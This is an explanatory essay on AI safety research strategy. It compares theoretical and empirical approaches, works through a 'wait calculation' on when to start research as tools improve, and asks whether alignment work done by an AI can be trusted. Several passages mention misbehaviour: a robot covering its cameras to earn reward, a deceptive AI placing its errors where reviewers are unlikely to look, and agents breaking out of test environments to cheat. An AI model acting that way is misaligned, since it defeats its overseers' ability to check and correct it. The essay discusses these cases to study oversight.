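Other safety researchers preferred to start with existing systems. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Steinhardt wrote with five others in 2016, used the example of a cleaning robot. If its designers reward it for seeing no mess, it might cover its cameras. If they reward it for moving a box across a room, it might knock over a vase on the way. Researchers could study both faults in ordinary machine learning systems without first settling how an ideal agent would reason.

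Their best argument was that a researcher can train a small system, try a remedy and find out within weeks whether it works, while a theorem about an idealised agent may take years and then describe a machine that nobody builds. MIRI had chosen questions meant to matter for almost any advanced AI, whether it came in ten years or a hundred. But the leading systems turned out to be language models trained on enormous amounts of text, and it isn't obvious how a theory of ideal decisions applies to them. Hanson made a similar point in 2019, saying that people usually anticipate problems usefully only when they have concrete designs to study.

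MIRI partly accepted this. In 2016 it added a second research plan for systems based on machine learning, which overlapped a fair amount with *Concrete Problems*. MIRI pursued several approaches at once, partly in case some of the problems had no practical solution. By 2020 MIRI researcher Evan Hubinger had compared eleven proposals for building safe AI with more or less existing methods. He asked whether each would be safe and whether it could match other systems in training cost and performance. The deadline makes cost and performance important, since companies may ignore a safe design that costs ten times as much as an unsafe one.

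But the experimenters can't be sure that their results will carry over to later systems. A program too weak to deceive its testers will pass a test of honesty whether or not it would deceive them if it could. Working on existing systems also doesn't show researchers which kind will come next. Someone who began in 2014 would probably have studied image recognition or programs that played video games, and might have had to start again when language models arrived. She would still have gained practice and a testing method she could use on the next kind of system.

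### The wait calculation

Later researchers also have better tools, so starting later can mean finishing sooner. In A. E. van Vogt's story "Far Centaurus", a crew spends centuries flying to another star and finds people there who left Earth later in faster ships. Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, worked out when such a crew should leave to arrive as early as possible if ships keep getting faster. In the early years, waiting one more year shortens the journey by more than a year, so a crew that waits arrives sooner. The best date to leave is when another year's wait would shorten the journey by exactly one year.

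Kennedy's example was a six-light-year trip to Barnard's Star, with growth of 1.4% a year. Accounts of his answer differ slightly. Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) quotes him as saying that the crew should leave in about 635 years and travel for 145, a total of 780 years. Centauri Dreams' *The Incentive Trap* (2017) gives his shortest total as 712 years.

Limits on progress also reduce the advantage of waiting. *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel* (Heller, 2017) considers probes that could reach Alpha Centauri in 20 years. Light takes a little over four years to get there, so no later probe could make the trip more than about 16 years faster. Delaying the launch by longer than that could never lead to an earlier arrival.

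Astronomers at the University of Arizona had already applied the same reasoning to computing in 1999. Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, assumed that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months. A calculation that takes *N* months on today's machine then finishes, after a wait of *s* months, in

*s* + *N* × 2^(−*s*/18)

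months. If the job would take less than 26 months today, it is best to start at once. If it would take 41 months, the quickest plan is to wait a year, buy a new computer and finish 26 months later, which saves about three months. A footnote says that the paper took two days to write.

Suppose a research task would take 20 years at today's speed, and better tools double a researcher's speed every four years. If she waits a year, the task shrinks to 16.8 years, so the wait saves 3.2 years of work. Each further year of waiting saves less, and waiting stops being worthwhile when the task has shrunk to 4/ln 2, or about 5.8 years, which happens after 7.2 years. If she starts then, she finishes 12.9 years from now.

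This treats a researcher like a starship, which can't change its engine on the way. Most researchers can adopt a better tool whenever one appears. If she starts now and does so continuously, the work she completes in *T* years, measured in years at today's speed, is

(4/ln 2) × (2^(*T*/4) − 1).

This reaches 20 when *T* is about 8.6. She finishes more than four years sooner, but works the whole time. She can also combine the two by waiting first and then adopting each new tool. The last two columns of the table show the chance of finishing before human-level AI arrives, if its chance of arriving in any year is 0.5% (Hanson's figure) or 10%.

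| Plan | Finished after | Years of work | In time at 0.5% a year | In time at 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start now, keep today's tools | 20 years | 20 | 90% | 12% |
| Wait 7.2 years, keep the tools of that date | 12.9 years | 5.8 | 94% | 26% |
| Wait 5 years, then adopt each new tool | 10.2 years | 5.2 | 95% | 34% |
| Start now, adopt each new tool | 8.6 years | 8.6 | 96% | 40% |

Starting now instead of waiting five years means finishing sooner but doing almost three and a half more years of work. At Hanson's rate, starting now raises the chance of success by less than one percentage point, and a researcher could reasonably spend those years on something else. At 10% a year it adds six points, which is a great deal if the alternative is a catastrophe. Much of the disagreement between Hanson and the people he criticised is therefore about when the deadline will come rather than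 the logic of waiting.

The calculation also assumes that better tools don't bring the deadline closer. If the people building the AI need 25 years at today's speed and use the same improving tools, they will finish in about 9.7 years. The safety researcher who starts now still finishes first, but her lead shrinks from five years to one. If she waits five years, she finishes half a year late.

Kennedy also warned that leaving earlier may be better if progress speeds up or slows down, and the same applies to research. Someone also has to build the faster ships. Likewise, if every safety researcher waits for better methods of studying AI, some of those methods will never be developed.

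### Building the AI researcher first

The most ambitious way to wait is to build an AI that does research and let it settle the remaining questions. In *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, OpenAI said that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours. OpenAI aims to have a full automated researcher by March 2028.

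Doing a well-defined task is different from deciding what is worth doing. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents in July on two research questions taken from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering and produced papers, but the original authors rejected both. An OpenAI model gave similar results on one of the questions. Two cases are a very small sample, and both companies have since released stronger models. But METR found a similar weakness in November, when none of the tests that AI models designed for it were useful.

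In an August 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, Ord discussed what kind of thinking research needs. If progress comes mostly from trying many small improvements and keeping the ones that work, current models may already be able to do this. If it depends on rare creative ideas, such as building intelligence from networks of simple units, they haven't yet shown that they can produce them. Much of alignment may depend on such ideas, because people don't agree on what a solution would look like.

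Anthropic's August 2026 study examined automated alignment work. Any such study needs tasks whose results someone can grade, so success is good evidence about gradable problems but much weaker evidence about others. Lean can check a 17-million-line mathematical proof that no person has read, but no comparable tool can check the claim that a new AI will behave well after its release.

### Trusting the AI researcher

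In 2014, Soares and Fallenstein wrote that people needn't solve every part of the problem in advance, because early advanced systems could do some of it "if the research done by those early systems can be sufficiently trusted". Whether people can trust that research is an open question. An AI with poor vision can still help to improve computer vision, because people can check whether the new program recognises more pictures. But designers can't safely give the job of making AI honest to an AI that has a reason to deceive them.

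How much checking AI research needs depends on what might be wrong with it. Suppose a company's case that its next system is safe relies on 20 results from an AI researcher, each with a 98% chance of being right. The chance that all 20 are right is 67%. If human reviewers find and correct four-fifths of the mistakes, that chance rises to 92%. But this assumes that the mistakes are accidental. A deceptive system would put its errors where reviewers were least likely to look, and the four-fifths figure would no longer apply. AI agents have already broken out of their test environments to cheat on tests, so reviewers can't assume that every mistake is accidental.

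Supporters of automation can trust AI systems gradually, testing each stage before moving to the next. They can begin with tasks whose answers people can verify, and use weaker systems that they understand better to check the work of stronger ones. This works only if every checker is good enough to catch bad work by the system above it. Testing that requires experiments on real models, which people can start now.

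Speed alone doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose people are four years from building a system too dangerous to release without an alignment solution, and five years from finding that solution. If automated researchers then make all research ten times as fast, the dangerous system arrives in about five months and the solution in six, so the system still comes first. Automation helps only if it speeds up safety work more than everything else, or if companies move enough of their AI labour to safety and hold back the rest.

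Better tools also affect which part of the safety work people should do first. Suppose that 5 of the 20 years in the earlier example consist of work that better tools can't speed up, such as learning how to judge an AI researcher's honesty, and that people can do the parts in either order. They would finish after 9.3 years if they did this work first and after 12.4 if they left it until last, because doing it first means they have better tools for the other 15 years of work.
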